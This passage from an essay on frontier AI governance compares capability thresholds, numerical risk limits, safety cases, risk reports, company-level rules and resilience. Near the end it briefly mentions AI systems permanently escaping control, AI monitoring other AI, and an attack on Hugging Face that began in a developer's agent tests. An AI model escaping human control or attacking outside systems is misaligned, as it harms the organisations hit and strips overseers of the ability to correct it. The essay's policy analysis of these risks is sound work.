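A coarse rule can protect people better than a precise one that takes too long to apply to every model. Suppose developers plan to release 100 models, of which 30 are dangerous. A quick test flags 80% of the dangerous models but also wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones. A detailed assessment catches 98% of the dangerous models it examines, but the regulator has staff for only 40 assessments.

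- **Cheap test alone.** It catches 24 dangerous models and wrongly restricts 14 safe ones.
- **Detailed assessment alone.** If the regulator picks 40 models at random, about 12 will be dangerous, and it will catch nearly all of those.
- **Both.** The cheap test flags 38 models, which the regulator has the staff to assess. It catches 23 or 24 dangerous models and can clear most of the safe ones.

The numbers are invented, but they show why a crude level can be worth keeping as a filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using training compute as such a filter, then testing capability to decide which models need stronger safeguards.

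Governments can also update an outdated threshold if the law allows it. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds without new legislation, and that California's SB 53 requires a yearly reassessment. Yearly reviews could still lag behind AI progress, because METR's time horizon would grow tenfold between them at its recent pace.

### Alternatives to a single level

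The main alternatives keep more information than a single level, or rely less on measuring capability.

| Alternative | What it needs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A profile of several capabilities | A good test for each ability | There are too many combinations to write a rule for each |
| A numerical limit on risk | Reliable estimates of probability and harm | Disasters that have never happened |
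| A safety case | A defined system and use, and a critical reader | Dangers that nobody thought of |
| Periodic risk reports | Honest data and outside review | A report of high risk may have no consequence |
| Rules for companies | A way to decide which companies count | Small developers and models that anyone can download |
| Resilience | Defenders who can act in time | Damage that nobody can repair |

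The obvious way to describe uneven capability is a profile that grades each ability separately. A profile can show that a model is excellent at hacking and poor at planning, whereas a single level would hide one of these facts. But profiles are hard to act on, because ten abilities with three grades each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible profiles, and no legislature can write a response to each.

Designers therefore usually reduce a profile to a few levels again. The TrustX framework grades an agent on twelve scales, which allow 531,441 combinations, and sorts these into three tiers. The highest grade decides the tier, so more than 99% of the combinations are in the top tier and only one, a 1 on every scale, is in the bottom tier. Real agents are not spread evenly over the combinations, but the framework still discards most of the detail it has collected.

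Separate rules for separate abilities would work better. If a model's hacking score triggered only controls on hacking, the law would need ten rules instead of 59,049. Some controls can't be divided this way, though. A company can only protect a model's weights as a whole, so the model's most dangerous ability has to set the security standard.

### Numerical limits on risk

A risk threshold is a limit on how severe and how likely a harm may be. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. In British nuclear regulation, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, companies in many industries must reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost far more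 than it is worth.

The British rule also has three levels, but they are levels of risk, which is the quantity that matters. It puts a common minor hazard and a rare severe one on the same scale, which capability levels can't do. Risk thresholds also make it harder for a company to decide after a test that the result was acceptable, because it has committed to a number beforehand. They leave the company free to choose its own safeguards, so the rule doesn't lock in methods that soon go out of date.

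The weakness is that the risk is hard to estimate. If a developer puts the yearly risk at 1 in 100,000 but could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the true figure could be anywhere from the bottom to the top of the British middle band. Plane makers have records of many millions of flights, but nobody has data on AI systems that permanently escape control. A company that needs a low estimate to release its system also has a reason to choose optimistic assumptions.

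Koessler and colleagues therefore propose an indirect use. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then models how a particular ability could lead to harm and works out the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. Testers measure only the ability. This keeps the practical advantages of a capability threshold and gives a reason for where it is set.

Rough estimates can be good enough when the answer isn't close. Anterola and colleagues found that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion of harm a year across the whole range of estimates for the current cost of cybercrime. But their conclusion about access for vetted users depended on guesses about how well the vetting worked. A regulator could use the first result with some confidence but should not rely on the second.

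Someone also has to set the threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to elected governments. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy an engineer's role ends with measuring the risk. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators are the most legitimate people to decide, although they encourage companies to experiment in the meantime.

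Governments can't simply copy a risk limit from another industry. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. If a widely used AI system exposed all 340 million Americans to that risk, the limit would permit 34,000 deaths a year, not far below the toll on American roads. California's law specifies how severe the harm must be, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no maximum acceptable probability.

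### Safety cases and risk reports

A safety case replaces the single score with an argument that can change as the system improves. A developer might show that a weak model can't carry out a serious cyberattack. Once the model can, the developer has to show that the safeguards would stop an attack, and later perhaps that the model would not attempt one even if it could. These arguments roughly follow levels of capability, but the developer only has to admit that the old argument has failed, not name the level.

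The approach works best for mature machines with known faults. Ziosi and colleagues warn that it loses value when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, and that it can't rule out dangers nobody has identified. General models have all of these problems, because their users keep finding new things to do with them. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have also weakened the term's meaning by using it for claims nobody can verify.

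Even a mature machine can have a worthless safety case. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was only about a year old. In 2009 an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the document was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe. Required to argue that the aircraft was safe, they had produced paperwork instead of looking for faults. An AI safety case therefore needs a reader with the skill and authority to reject it.

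Periodic risk reports are less demanding. Every few months, a company describes its models' abilities, its safeguards and the remaining danger, as Anthropic has done since it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Reports can cover things that nobody anticipated when setting thresholds, and they don't give a company a reason to deny that it has crossed one. They also show gradual change if each report uses the same starting point.

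That condition often fails. Companies compare a new model's risk with different baselines, including their own previous model and competitors' models. If each release added 10% to the risk of the one before, a company could truthfully report every increase as small, yet after twelve releases the risk would have more than tripled (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1).

A report also doesn't oblige anyone to act. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that in the past two years each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments, and that no outside standard prevented this. ARI has an interest in this conclusion because it campaigns for federal rules, but the changes to Anthropic's policy fit the description. Reports would be much stronger if a regulator could order a pause after reading one.

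### Rules for companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A regulator would look at how each developer does research, protects its model weights, tests its systems and decides what to release.

Regulating the whole company avoids the question of which level each model belongs in. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the frontier moves so fast that a threshold based on today's best model soon describes an old one. Rules for the whole company could also cover models it uses only internally. They would suit a case like Anthropic's in November 2026, when the company crossed a threshold but its newest model did not.

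*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) supports company rules as a foundation because much of a system's ability now comes from sources outside the model, such as longer reasoning or better tools. A company can order a new review when it adds either. But the paper warns that licensing may protect established companies from competitors and that compliance can become a formality. Company rules also do little about a model whose weights are already public, since the people who modify it may not work for any company.

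The rules still need a threshold for which companies they cover. If it is based on yearly AI spending, a company can stay just below it or split in two, as some French employers might. A small drug-discovery company would be exempt even if its software could design nerve agents. Company rules therefore work much better for leading developers than for specialised tools, which need rules based on the particular danger each poses.

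The American government may be moving towards this approach. Lawfare reports that officials are considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. The organisation could update technical standards faster than Congress can. A government agency would supervise it to reduce the risk of the companies controlling it. Companies could appeal its decisions to the agency and then to a federal court.

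### Resilience without superintelligence

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the top row, superintelligence, as a basis for policy. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades as people learned to use them. They argue that a single scale of intelligence confuses what a system can do in a test with its power to change the world, and that this power depends on the access and resources people give it.

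They also oppose keeping advanced AI in a few hands. They expect it to spread despite such restrictions, and think a society that relied on them would then have little protection. They favour resilience instead, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. Email providers can block fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. Hospitals can fix flaws in their software and keep backups, and DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Governments can fund these defences, require incident reports and protect whistleblowers.

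Most of these measures have the practical advantage that nobody has to assess a model first. They work against open models, stolen models and human criminals. They are also worth having whether AI turns out to be ordinary or extraordinary, and Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should choose policies on that basis when experts disagree so deeply.

The case for relying on resilience alone depends heavily on society having time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to provide years for this, even if abilities improve quickly in the laboratory. The growth in AI's abilities since they wrote doesn't directly refute this, because a model can be able to do a job long before most employers use it. But the attack on Hugging Face didn't depend on wide adoption, because it began inside a developer's own tests. Better defences at Hugging Face or stricter rules for the laboratory that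 ran the agents might have limited the damage.

Resilience is also weakest against permanent loss of control over AI, the danger that the top row addresses. A hospital can restore its records from a backup after an attack, but a society could not undo a permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such a loss is unlikely, since people can limit an AI's access and use other AI systems to monitor it. If they are right, a ban on superintelligence would sacrifice benefits for little gain, but a government that relied only on resilience would be unable to recover if they are wrong.
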